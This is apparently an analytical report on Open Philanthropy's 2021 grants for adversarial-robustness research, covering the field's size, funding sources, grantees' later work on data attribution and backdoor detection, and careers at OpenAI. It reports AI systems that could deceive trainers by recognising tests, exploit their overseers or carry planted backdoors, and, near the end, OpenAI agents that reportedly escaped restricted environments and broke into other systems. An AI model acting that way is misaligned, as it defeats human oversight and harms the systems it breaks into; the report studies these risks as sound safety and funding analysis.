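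They also described an attack in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures and waits for the model to get one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier, because it lowers accuracy on such pictures. The attack would succeed about two and a half times as often against the seven-step model of Shafahi and colleagues as against their ordinary one. Goodfellow disagreed with the co-authors on how much weight to give these errors. For security, Goodfellow argued, it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it, and gradient attacks find errors very predictably.

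For a funder interested in alignment, the bigger problem was that the defences didn't carry over to other attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had originally meant small pixel changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, and they hoped that solving it would help with harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues tested this hope on the defence that Mądry's group had built for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its stated limits. When they let the attacker change the background freely, as long as the digit stayed readable, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, and typically took only six tries.

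Catherine Olsson, who investigated most of the 2021 grants, knew about these problems, having commented on Gilmer and colleagues' paper three years earlier. Olsson partly answered them in *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* (2019), which separates studying adversarial examples as an unsolved research problem from studying them as a real-world threat. On this view, the altered panda is worth studying because nobody knows how to prevent such a simple failure, even if no criminal would ever use it. Olsson left open which lines of research would give valuable insights in the long run and which were dead ends.

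This is a reasonable defence of the field as basic research, and Goodfellow said something similar in the 2018 paper. But a toy problem is only worth years of work if people learn something from it that applies elsewhere, and by 2018 the solutions were already failing to provide that. The failures might still be instructive. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many defences, argued this to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, offering the field's history as a cautionary tale because it is relatively easy to make a model look aligned.

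### Slow progress in a crowded field

FAR.AI believed that most plans for alignment would fail if their helper systems were easy to exploit, but it did not recommend robustness as the main thing to work on. It thought the field already had plenty of researchers and had made only modest progress.

Its forecasts were pessimistic even though it set a low bar, counting robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. Together, these subjective estimates imply an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable to that degree.

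FAR.AI therefore preferred what it called fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some of the models involved are vulnerable. This is similar to limiting what a computer program is allowed to do, so that a flaw does less damage, instead of fixing the flaw itself. For example, developers could keep the main system from interacting with the tools that test it, and use several different tests so that safety doesn't depend on any single one.

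Developers could also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest overseer. The overseer would then only have to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly, rather than resist every new trick the first time. If the retrained system behaved differently from the old one, that might reveal that the old one had been exploiting the overseer.

Fault tolerance doesn't remove the need for robustness altogether, as FAR.AI recognised. Some core part of the system still has to be trustworthy. An attack that fools one model often fools others, so several tests can fail together. Developers also can't fully isolate a helper that supplies the training signal. But fault tolerance might reduce the problem by leaving fewer and simpler parts to protect.

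FAR.AI also saw gaps in the crowded field. It wanted more research on attackers who face no artificial limits, on language models and game-playing systems, and on guarantees that cover only catastrophic outcomes. Much of this resembles what Open Philanthropy requested two years later. But FAR.AI published its case in March 2023, after Open Philanthropy had awarded nearly all of its university grants for robustness. Gleave (2024) described jailbreaks as still far from solved in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk for FAR.AI.

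### Failures without an attacker

A system with the wrong goals could resist every jailbreak and still be dangerous. Most of the failures that Beckstead and Bergal described in the 2022 request involve systems like this. If a system learns to deceive the people who train it, making it harder for outsiders to trick won't stop the deception.

FAR.AI worried less about the opposite case, a system with good goals that people can trick. It thought such a system would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if the system could improve itself and repair its weaknesses. But if robustness is never solved, hostile governments or misaligned AI systems could trick even a system with good goals into acting against people's interests.

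The main reply is that an attacker can be useful for testing. As with other rare failures, a deliberate search may find bad behaviour that would otherwise appear by accident after release.

But finding strings of gibberish that make a model swear reveals little about what it would do as an agent with access to a company's accounts. This is probably why Open Philanthropy wanted the search to focus on inputs that could plausibly arise by accident, and on behaviour that achieves a forbidden goal.

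A deceptive system would be even harder to test, because it might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Open Philanthropy proposed studying this with backdoors (also called trojans), the planted behaviours that competitors had to detect in Tramèr and Rando's contest. It compared these experiments to a challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The researchers know the bad behaviour is there, so they can measure how often the standard methods detect or remove it. If those methods miss a planted backdoor, a clean result on an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

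## Did robustness research need philanthropic money?

Adversarial robustness was one of the most active topics in machine learning when Open Philanthropy made its 2021 grants, and the US government had already planned to spend several times as much on it. The field would almost certainly have continued without philanthropic money, but some of its researchers might have left or worked on something less useful for AI safety.

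Grantmakers use the word "additionality" for the difference a grant made compared with no grant. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from how crowded the field was and who else was paying for it.

### How crowded the field was

People were studying attacks on machine learning well before the discovery that neural networks were vulnerable to them. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, dates the first important work to 2004. The discovery about neural networks brought a rush of interest, but the number of papers was still small. *Wild Patterns* counted more than 150 new ones online in two years.

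The best running count after that is Nicholas Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples. A reading list by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, put the total at over 1,000. A 2021 version of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, gave a figure of more than 3,000 and called robustness one of the most studied topics in machine learning. Carlini's list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list and had added 2,806 entries by 1 September 2026.

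The differences between these running totals show roughly how fast the lists grew. From 2021 to 2025 the original list grew by about 2,500 papers a year. The continuation has grown by about 2,900 a year, or 244 a month, and it added 226 in August 2026. So the field may have stopped growing quickly, though the two lists aren't strictly comparable. Waseda University uses a classifier trained on Carlini's entries and keeps any paper it scores at 40% or more.

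Many of these papers are preprints that anyone could post. But *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) found that the leading computer vision and machine learning conferences and journals were also publishing a growing number of papers on the subject.

By these numbers, robustness research is not neglected in the usual sense. FAR.AI thought most alignment plans depended on robustness, but it recommended other work, partly because so many researchers were already studying robustness.

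### Many papers, few dependable defences

A field with many researchers can still produce too little of the work a funder wants. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences, needed real defences to attack, and its search found 1,652 papers that seemed to be about defending against adversarial examples. Its authors looked for public code, checked that they could run it, and ended up with 40 usable defences. Some of the 1,652 papers were probably about something else, and a defence without working code may still be sound. But *AutoAdvExBench* notes that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

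Rando and colleagues also wrote that even the toy problem of defending models against tiny pixel changes was still largely unsolved after a decade of considerable effort, and that careless testing had often held back progress.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the papers cited in surveys of AI security. Attack papers have outnumbered defence papers since about 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021, the year of Open Philanthropy's largest round. The count may partly reflect what survey writers chose to cite, and it is unreliable after 2022 because surveys take time to catch up with new papers.

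So a funder in 2021 could reasonably have thought that good defences were neglected even though robustness research was not. This is probably the best neglectedness argument for the grants. It is less clear that a lack of money was holding good defences back. Researchers had already produced hundreds of defences, but most of them didn't work or nobody could check them. More money for the same kind of research might only have produced more of the same papers. Money would help most if it went to unusually careful researchers, and the 2021 recipients included some. Matthias Hein, for instance, had already co-written *RobustBench*, which tests every defence with the same set of strong attacks.

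### Government and company money

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American academic science, set up a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning in 2018 with a five-year grant of $9.98 million. Patrick McDaniel of Penn State led it, with six other researchers at five universities. Two of the six, Dan Boneh and Dawn Song, also received Open Philanthropy grants for robustness or machine-learning security. The NSF award ran until September 2023, according to CPS-VO, so it overlapped with much of Song's 2021 grant.

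If the centre had split its money equally among the seven researchers, each would have had about $285,000 a year. Song's grant from Open Philanthropy was worth $110,000 a year.

The centre's subject was broader than adversarial examples, though. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes three goals: defending trained models against malicious inputs, finding training methods that resist manipulation, and addressing problems such as model theft and machine-made fake content.

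The US military's research agency, DARPA, was planning to spend more. In February 2019 it announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). "We've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities", its manager, Hava Siegelmann, said in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019). DARPA complained that each existing defence worked only against the attacks its designers had in mind. It wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that would cover many kinds of attack at once, and a common testbed for testing them. The work would begin with images and move on to video and audio.

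DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal year 2019 and a request for $17.244 million for 2020. The two-year total of $23.3 million is more than four times the whole 2021 round of philanthropic grants, though these are planned figures and actual spending may have differed.

Some of the GARD money went to companies. Intel was the prime contractor for a four-year project with Georgia Tech, and described the project's value only as "multimillion-dollar". DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's shared tools, including the testbed and a toolbox for attacking and defending models. Researchers from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and two defence contractors, MITRE and Two Six Technologies, built these tools.

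Companies also did a good deal of robustness research themselves. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) mentions a contest that Google Brain, then a Google AI laboratory, sponsored to encourage models that never make a confident mistake. In the 2021 version of *RobustBench*, DeepMind, also a Google laboratory, held the top three places for small colour pictures with pixel values changed by up to 8/255. Its best model classified 66.56% of attacked pictures correctly. Mądry's group had managed 45.8% in 2017 against a weaker set of attacks, so accuracy had risen by at least 20 points in four years.

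That happened before the 2021 grants could have had much effect, and the winning models were very large. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute even for small networks. A professor with $110,000 a year from Open Philanthropy could hardly have trained models as large as DeepMind's, so the grants were more likely to make a difference in work that needed ideas or careful testing than in competing for the top score.

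### Comparing the amounts

Spread over three years, the 2021 grants come to about $1.8 million a year, slightly less than NSF was paying for its one centre.

| Money | Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants | Three years | $5.37 million | $1.8 million |
| NSF centre | October 2018 to September 2023 | $9.98 million | $2.0 million |
| GARD, planned | Fiscal years 2019 and 2020 | $23.3 million | $11.7 million |

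The comparison is crude and could understate or overstate Open Philanthropy's share. If only a third of the centre's money went on malicious inputs, Open Philanthropy was spending about 2.7 times as much on them each year as the centre was. But the table leaves out every other NSF grant, all the European and Asian governments, and whatever the companies spent on their own researchers. Adding any of these would make Open Philanthropy's share smaller. It looks like a medium-sized funder that the field did not depend on.

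Counting students gives a similar result. If a student cost about $57,000 a year, as Cihang Xie's second grant suggests, the whole 2021 round could have supported about 31 students for three years. If each wrote two papers a year on adversarial examples (a generous guess), they would have produced about 63 papers a year. Carlini's list was growing by roughly 2,500 papers a year, so the grants would account for at most about 2.5% of the field's output.

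This figure is good evidence that the grants didn't determine the size of the field. It doesn't show whether those 63 papers would have existed anyway, or whether they were better than the other 2,400. It also doesn't show that researchers could have gone to one of the larger funders instead. About $890,000 of the 2021 money, a sixth of the total, went to Tübingen, and NSF mostly funds American institutions. GARD's contracts required teams to work towards DARPA's own goals, which wouldn't suit everyone.

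### Who paid for the early results

In their 2017 paper on adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues wrote that NSF, a Google research fellowship and a Sloan Foundation fellowship had supported Mądry, Makelov and Dimitris Tsipras. Ludwig Schmidt had a Google PhD fellowship, and the fifth author, Adrian Vladu, had NSF money. The group also thanked a colleague for the use of computers.

Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras later received 46% of the 2021 money between them. Other funders had therefore supported all three of them while they did the work that made them attractive to Open Philanthropy. (Sloan is a philanthropy too, so the paper did have some charitable money behind it, though not from anyone concerned with AI risk in particular.)

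Two years later, Mądry's group listed even more funders. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that models are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that do help predict the label but that people don't notice. It acknowledges six NSF grants, including the one behind the 2017 paper, along with Microsoft, Intel, a research laboratory that IBM runs with MIT, and a fellowship from the chipmaker Analog Devices.

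Other well-known work of the period had similar backers. Florian Tramèr, Boneh and others wrote *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which describes a defence that trains a model on attacks generated against other models. The paper acknowledges support from a Google PhD fellowship and two US Army research bodies. The fellowship and one of the Army bodies also supported CleverHans, a widely used software library of attacks, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). German public bodies paid for Hein's part in *RobustBench*.

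Open Philanthropy is in none of these lists. It couldn't have been in those from the 2017 papers, since it first funded robustness research in 2018. But together the lists make it hard to argue that work on the field's central problem depended on philanthropic money. By 2019 a strong group at MIT could get money from the government and several large companies at once.

Acknowledgements are limited evidence because they name funders without giving amounts, and a group that had plenty of money in 2019 may not have had it in 2021. An NSF project on adversarially robust machine learning at MIT ended in July 2021, the same year as Mądry's $1.43 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The dates are consistent with that grant filling a real gap, but also with Mądry's group being able to win another NSF grant easily.

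The grants came too late to influence most of the field's founding results, which appeared before 2021, but most of its papers came afterwards. Carlini's list had about 3,000 papers by 2021, less than a fifth of the 16,503 on the list and its continuation by September 2026. A grant in 2021 could still have influenced most of the research, including nearly all of the work on chatbots.

### What if someone else would have paid?

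Suppose that, without Open Philanthropy, other funders would have paid for a share p of the work that the 2021 grants supported. The amount of extra robustness research is then

(1 − p) × $5.37 million

If the research had a 30% chance of happening without the grants, they bought about $3.8 million of additional research; if the chance was 90%, they bought about $0.5 million. Nobody outside the labs knows the actual chance, but it was probably high for Mądry and lower for someone starting a first faculty job.

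The rest of the money doesn't vanish, though. If NSF would have funded a lab and no longer needs to, it can fund the next applicant. Let R be the value of a dollar of the lab's robustness work to Open Philanthropy, and D the value of a dollar of whatever the other funder does with the money it has saved. The grant is then worth, per dollar,

(1 − p) × R + p × D

When a philanthropic grant pays for robustness research that NSF would otherwise have funded, NSF can spend the money on its next applicant. To a funder who mainly cares about risks from advanced AI, that is probably worth little, because the next applicant might be working on databases. If it is worth nothing, and there is an 80% chance that the robustness research would have been funded anyway, a dollar of that research has to be five times as valuable as a dollar of alignment research that nobody else would fund for the two grants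 to do equal good. This is why funders care so much about neglectedness, and why the availability of other funding counts against the robustness grants even for someone who thinks the research was important.

All this assumes that the $5.37 million would otherwise have gone to something better. But in April 2022 Open Philanthropy found about $16.6 million for other alignment projects, so the robustness grants hadn't used up its budget. One of its grantmakers later said that a shortage of staff, not money, had limited its funding of technical research. If that was already true in 2021, the robustness grants displaced other work mainly by taking up weeks of Catherine Olsson's and others' time. Grants to well-known professors for work they were already doing may have been quick to assess. A high p would then matter less, because a grant with modest additionality could still be worth a few days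 of an investigator's time.

### How the grants could still have mattered

Philanthropic money most plausibly made a difference by supporting people early in their careers. Six of the twelve grants, with 48% of the money, went to early-career researchers. Someone setting up a first lab has few students and a short record of winning grants, so $320,000 can determine whether the lab takes on two more students. Open Philanthropy evidently thought Xie and Aditi Raghunathan were worth supporting again, since it gave each of them a second grant. This doesn't prove that either of them lacked other sources of funding, and researchers with such good publications often have them. Schmidt and Tsipras had found other support as students, but student funding usually ends with the degree.

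Philanthropic money may also have come with fewer conditions. The 2018 gift to Boneh and Tramèr was unrestricted, and the University of Tübingen recorded Matthias Bethge's later grant as general support. By contrast, Intel and Georgia Tech had to spend the first phase of GARD improving object detection in pictures and video, and the NSF centre had promised a summer school, an online course and talks for high-school students on top of its research. A lab with flexible money could switch from image classifiers to chatbots as soon as chatbots looked more important, without asking permission. However, the public descriptions of most of the 2021 grants give a purpose but no terms, so it is unclear how free the recipients were.

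It is harder to believe that the grants steered research. Open Philanthropy wanted the field to move towards questions that matter for advanced AI, and neither NSF nor DARPA was paying for that shift. DARPA wanted systems that the military could rely on when an enemy was trying to deceive them. If Open Philanthropy redirected even a few good researchers, it paid for something that the larger funders didn't. But the grant descriptions mostly name the subject that the recipient was already known for, and they mention no safety questions that the lab had to answer. A professor could have taken the money and written the same papers as before without breaking the agreement. Any steering would have had to come through conversations with the grant investigators or the recipients' own interest in the funder's reasons.

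Those conversations might have been valuable in themselves. Daniel Dewey planned in 2017 to build a field, which is easier if mainstream researchers know people who worry about AI risk and take them seriously. The best example is Tramèr, who went from the 2018 gift to three later grants for work on language models. His case supports the relationship argument, but it is only one case, and Open Philanthropy picked him because it already thought highly of him. Much of the field also turned to language models in those years, with or without a grant.

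Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an evaluation of the 2021 grants, or any estimate of what the recipients would have done without them. It could have done a fairly simple evaluation by asking each lab which other grants it had applied for, and how many students it would have turned away and which projects it would have dropped without the money. The answers would be biased, since few people tell a funder that they didn't need the money, but they would at least distinguish Mądry's well-supported group from the new labs.

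A stricter test would compare the funded researchers with similar ones whom Open Philanthropy considered and turned down. Outsiders can't do this, because the public record only includes the grants it made. Even with a full list of candidates, twelve labs would be a very small sample, and Open Philanthropy presumably chose the people it expected to do best. If the funded labs later did more for AI safety than the others, it would be hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the money and how much to Open Philanthropy's skill in choosing whom to fund.

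## What did the funded labs do during and after the grants?

Mądry's group thanked Open Philanthropy in at least six papers between October 2021 and January 2024, but only one of them is a conventional study of how to make image classifiers robust. By 2022, much of the group's work was about how training data shapes a model's answers. Other grantees moved to other subjects too, and a few later gained influence over AI safety. Kolter, for example, leads the OpenAI committee that has the final say on releasing new models.

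Grantees might have produced the same results with other funding, and their expertise might have served AI safety later whoever paid for it. An acknowledgement is good evidence that a grant helped pay for a paper, but it doesn't show that the paper depended on the grant. A grantee's later job in AI safety is weak evidence that the grant achieved anything.

### A change of subject at MIT

Open Philanthropy gave Mądry a grant for research on adversarial robustness, and the earliest of the six papers fits that subject best. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) is about attackers who can change one part of a picture in any way, for example with a sticker on a road sign. It uses a method related to randomised smoothing to guarantee that such a patch can't change the model's answer. The resulting models are about as accurate on ordinary pictures as unprotected models.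 They are up to a hundred times faster than earlier models of this kind, but still two to five times slower than a standard network.

Four months later the group published *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), a quite different paper on which training pictures lead a model to give a particular answer. It grew out of the group's 2019 argument that classifiers rely on useful patterns that people don't notice, which naturally raised the question of which examples a model had learned those patterns from.

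### How data attribution works

Data attribution means tracing a model's output back to the training examples responsible for it. The obvious test, removing one example and retraining the model, is unreliable because one picture out of 50,000 rarely makes a visible difference, and two models trained on identical data can give different outputs by chance.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore removed thousands of examples at a time. They chose one test picture and trained many models, each on a different random half of the training set. For each model they recorded the margin on the test picture, which is the score for the correct label minus the highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a simple formula that predicts the margin from the list of examples the model had seen:

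margin ≈ w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model trained on example i and 0 if it didn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that example. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one answer depends on fairly few examples.

Suppose a model recognises a picture of a dog with a margin of 3, and 200 training pictures each have a weight of 0.02. Removing all 200 should lower the margin by 4, to −1, so the retrained model would misclassify the picture.

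Surprisingly, a sum this simple can predict the outcome of training a neural network. On new random halves of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99, though Ilyas and colleagues had little explanation for why the sum worked. The formula also worked for deliberate removals. For half of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures was enough to make the model's answer wrong. Mislabeling 35 training pictures, or 0.07% of the set, had the same effect.

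Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to find a flaw in CIFAR-10, which robustness researchers had used for years. They showed people each test picture beside the ten training pictures with the largest weights. For about 10% of the test pictures, most viewers thought that one of the training pictures came from the same scene. A model can get such a test picture right partly because it saw the same picture, or a very similar one, in training.

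The method requires training an enormous number of models. Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million in total, including 300,000 on random halves of CIFAR-10. Training those 300,000 would take about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors. This is feasible for tiny image classifiers that train in 17 seconds, but not for large language models.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, found a method that costs less than a hundredth as much on average. Instead of retraining, it estimates the effect of removing an example from the gradient of the model's output with respect to its parameters. (Adversarial attacks also use gradients, but with respect to the input.) The gradient of a large model has millions or billions of entries, so TRAK compresses it with a random projection down to a few thousand numbers, which roughly preserves how similar any two examples are. It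 then treats the network as a linear model and applies a formula that statisticians have used since 1981. For a test example z, the score of training example i is

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where φ is a compressed gradient, Φ is the table of all the training examples' compressed gradients, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example i. An example scores highly if it pushes the parameters in the direction that helps with z, and if the model hasn't already mastered it. The middle term corrects for examples that teach much the same thing. TRAK averages the scores over several models and sets the smallest to zero.

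Park and colleagues tested TRAK by using it to identify the texts from which a language model had learned particular facts. When they removed the highest-scoring texts and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 34%, compared with 12% when they removed the texts that stated the facts. One possible reason is that the model had learned from the form of other sentences. For instance, a text saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian might help the model infer that a person from Korea is Korean.

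This result suggests that data attribution could help with alignment by tracing a model's bad behaviour to the training documents that caused it. If a model starts to deceive its users, searching for documents about deception may not find the ones responsible. However, Park and colleagues traced facts, not bad behaviour, and their model had only 300 million parameters.

TRAK's scores were also fairly rough. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between its predictions and the results of retraining was about 0.36, where 1 is perfect. A later method, described in *MAGIC* (2025), comes close to 1 when it predicts the effect of removing 1% of the data at random, but it gets less accurate as the share removed approaches 20%.

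### Poisoned data and protected photographs

Two more of the six papers applied these ideas to security and misuse. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses datamodels to look for training images that an attacker has poisoned to plant a backdoor. It argues that a backdoor's trigger is no different in kind from any other pattern in the data, so a defender can't find it without a further assumption. The paper assumes that the trigger is the strongest pattern.

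In one test, an undefended model correctly classified only 19.9% of pictures containing the trigger. After the researchers removed the 10% of training pictures that looked most suspicious and retrained the model, it classified 85.1% correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two percentage points. An older defence did slightly better in six of the eight tests but clearly worse in another, where it scored 71.3% and the newer defence scored 84.7%.

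The assumption failed in the test with the most poisoned pictures. Even a random half of the training set contained so much poison that the trigger worked equally well in every model, so the datamodels had no variation to explain. Using random subsets of 30% instead of 50% solved the problem. But a defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned may not know that the subsets are too large.

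*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) uses adversarial examples to protect photographs from AI editing. Before posting a photograph, a person adds an invisible change to it, computed with projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry's group had made standard in 2017. If someone else asks an image generator to edit the protected photograph, the result looks unrealistic. In one example, the generator could turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture, but failed on the protected version. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

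The protection has serious limits, which the paper acknowledges. Cropping or rotating the photograph may remove it, and it may not work on future image generators. The paper proposes that developers train new generators to respond to the old protections, which would require their cooperation. Robustness research had shown how easily an attacker can fool a model, but here the person being protected is the one who has to fool the model, and has to succeed every time.

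The last of the six, *DsDm* (2024), uses datamodels to choose training data, mainly to improve model performance, though the method might also help to exclude harmful material. The group also began to study language models more directly. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for identifying which parts of a prompt led a language model to make a particular statement. This can help to check whether a source supports an answer and to detect text planted to mislead the model.

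So a good deal of the work that came out of Open Philanthropy's robustness funding was on something else. That probably wasn't a bad outcome for a funder that wanted robustness only as a means to safety. By early 2022 it was asking other applicants for ways to look inside models, and data attribution is closer to that than another small gain in accuracy on adversarial images would have been.

### What the acknowledgements establish

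All six papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, so its money almost certainly contributed to them. But they also all acknowledge the same National Science Foundation award and the same DARPA contract. Mądry already had both in February 2020, when *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) listed them. He had substantial government funding for this kind of work before Open Philanthropy's grant, and still had government funding when the grant was nearly over.

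Datamodels would therefore probably have existed without the grant. The project also had help unrelated to Open Philanthropy, since it began with 5,000 trained models shared by two other researchers, Chiyuan Zhang and Vitaly Feldman.

The acknowledgements don't give amounts, though, so Open Philanthropy's share may have been large. The grant could have supported around eight students, and *Datamodels* had only four authors besides Mądry. Without the money, he might have taken on fewer students and published TRAK a year later, or never. But the whole line of research probably didn't depend on the grant.

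The 2020 paper is also evidence about Open Philanthropy's much smaller gift to Stanford, $100,000 in 2018. Tramèr, who wrote the paper with Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, thanked Open Philanthropy alongside the Swiss and American national science foundations. The paper became important for how researchers test defences. Part of the gift would be a low price for helping to fund it, although Tramèr's other funders might well have paid for the work anyway.

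The German research ministry and an American intelligence research agency funded Brendel's work on the same paper. He and Mądry both had other funders when they received their grants in 2021.

### The other labs

Open Philanthropy's pages on the other grants give a research subject but list no papers, so it is easier to tell what these researchers worked on than which results the grants funded.

Schmidt's grant from Open Philanthropy was also for adversarial robustness, but much of his work in these years was on datasets and on natural distribution shift, where data differs from the training data without anyone having attacked it. Photographs taken in another country are an example. Park and colleagues cite two 2022 papers Schmidt co-wrote on models that match pictures with captions. In one, Schmidt and his co-authors argue that the training data determines how well these models handle such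 shifts. Within five years of their joint paper on adversarial training, Schmidt and Mądry were both mainly studying how data affects models.

Robin Jia, another 2021 grantee, applied the MIT group's datamodels method to language models. Jia and Ting-Yun Chang used it to choose prompt examples from which a model would learn a task more reliably. This is a small sign that the funded labs learned from one another, though *Datamodels* was publicly available.

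Hein and Xie stayed closest to the original subject, continuing to work on robust image models. Brendel's research turned partly to how vision models work internally. Raghunathan, whose second grant from Open Philanthropy was for adversarial examples, also studied how models change when developers retrain them on new data. Kolter's group moved furthest towards language-model safety, working on jailbreak attacks and defences against them.

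Song's later funding shows how far Open Philanthropy's own interests had moved. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records a $3,390,000 gift in June 2025 for a test of how well language models can carry out cyberattacks from start to finish. The gift is more than ten times Song's 2021 grant and 63% of the total for all twelve robustness grants made that year.

Song, like Tramèr, is a robustness researcher who later returned to Open Philanthropy for funding to work on language models. This is weak evidence that the earlier grant led to the later gift. The gift came through an open call for ways to test what models can do, and Song had been a leading security researcher long before 2021, so she would have been a strong applicant without the earlier grant.

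### Careers at OpenAI

Mądry moved to OpenAI in 2023, during his three-year grant, and became the first head of its Preparedness team. The team's job was to assess whether new models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. This work requires looking for the worst case, a habit that people learn in robustness research. He held the post for less than a year before OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning.

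La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that he resigned from OpenAI in May 2026 and returned in October to work with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. In the meantime, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Several of Mądry's students also went to OpenAI. Tsipras and Santurkar, both 2021 grantees, took jobs there. Another former student joined in June 2023 to work on language models, after a PhD on robust and reliable machine learning. Saachi Jain, who had written papers with Mądry and Tsipras, went on to lead safety work at the company.

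These moves only suggest that the grants had an effect. Companies that build language models were hiring from the whole field, including people whom Open Philanthropy hadn't funded. Carlini, for example, had Google's support in 2020, isn't among the recipients of the robustness grants, and later joined Anthropic. Three of the twelve lead researchers from 2021 took jobs at OpenAI. If about a quarter of good robustness researchers went to AI companies in those years, one would expect about three of the twelve to do so even if the grants had no effect.

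The three moves aren't independent either. Mądry, Tsipras and Santurkar came from the same MIT group, and people often follow their colleagues, so it may be better to count the moves as one research group joining one company.

A job at OpenAI doesn't necessarily help with safety either. Research on reasoning makes models more capable, which a funder worried about advanced AI might see as a drawback. Jain's work and Mądry's months at Preparedness are better examples of expertise being used for safety, but it is unclear how much of that expertise came from studying adversarial examples and how much from general skill at machine learning.

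### Kolter and the safety committee

Kolter probably has more formal power over AI safety than any other grantee. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024 while remaining a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and he leads the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say on releasing new models, including Astra, which came out in early September 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). He also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks, a fairly direct commercial use of his field's findings.

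Kolter's 2021 grant probably had little to do with any of this. Open Philanthropy gave him enough to support about two students, and he was already well known for randomised smoothing. OpenAI would have had good reasons to want him on its board even without the grant.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026 by a route other than robustness research. He helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings and later founded an organisation that studies whether models could threaten their makers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry wasn't on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

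Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the committee has used its power. By the time Christiano joined, OpenAI's agents had several times escaped their restricted environments and broken into other computer systems. 凤凰网 noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on these incidents. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, Kolter's seat is evidence that OpenAI values his expertise, but it does not yet show that his expertise has made OpenAI's models safer.

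## Did the field's ways of testing defences carry over to language models?

Researchers working on image classifiers slowly learned not to trust a new defence until someone who understood it had tried hard to break it. Most of their published defences turned out to be much weaker than they had thought. A few experienced researchers applied this lesson to chatbots, but many people who built defences for language models went back to weak tests. Strong tests are also harder to run on text than on images.

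### The record on images

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. In 2017, almost nobody who proposed an image defence tested it with one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers said these defences would withstand white-box attackers but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on hiding the model's weaknesses from standard attacks. David Wagner, who later received one of the 2021 grants, co-wrote the paper.

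In 2019, Carlini and colleagues, including three future grantees (Mądry, Brendel and Tsipras), turned this experience into a guide to testing defences. They called robustness a negative goal, because a defence works only if no attack within the threat model succeeds. Even many failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness unless they were serious attempts, so designers should try as hard as they can to break their own finished defences. Running well-known attacks on their default settings isn't enough, because those attacks were tuned against older defences.

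The advice also limits what attackers can claim. If designers promise that a defence will withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that makes larger changes may be worth publishing, but it doesn't break the defence.

By 2020 nearly all new image defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift to Stanford helped fund, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry checked whether these tests were good enough. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. For each defence, they read the paper and its code, wrote down where the original test might have gone wrong, and built their own attack within the original threat model.

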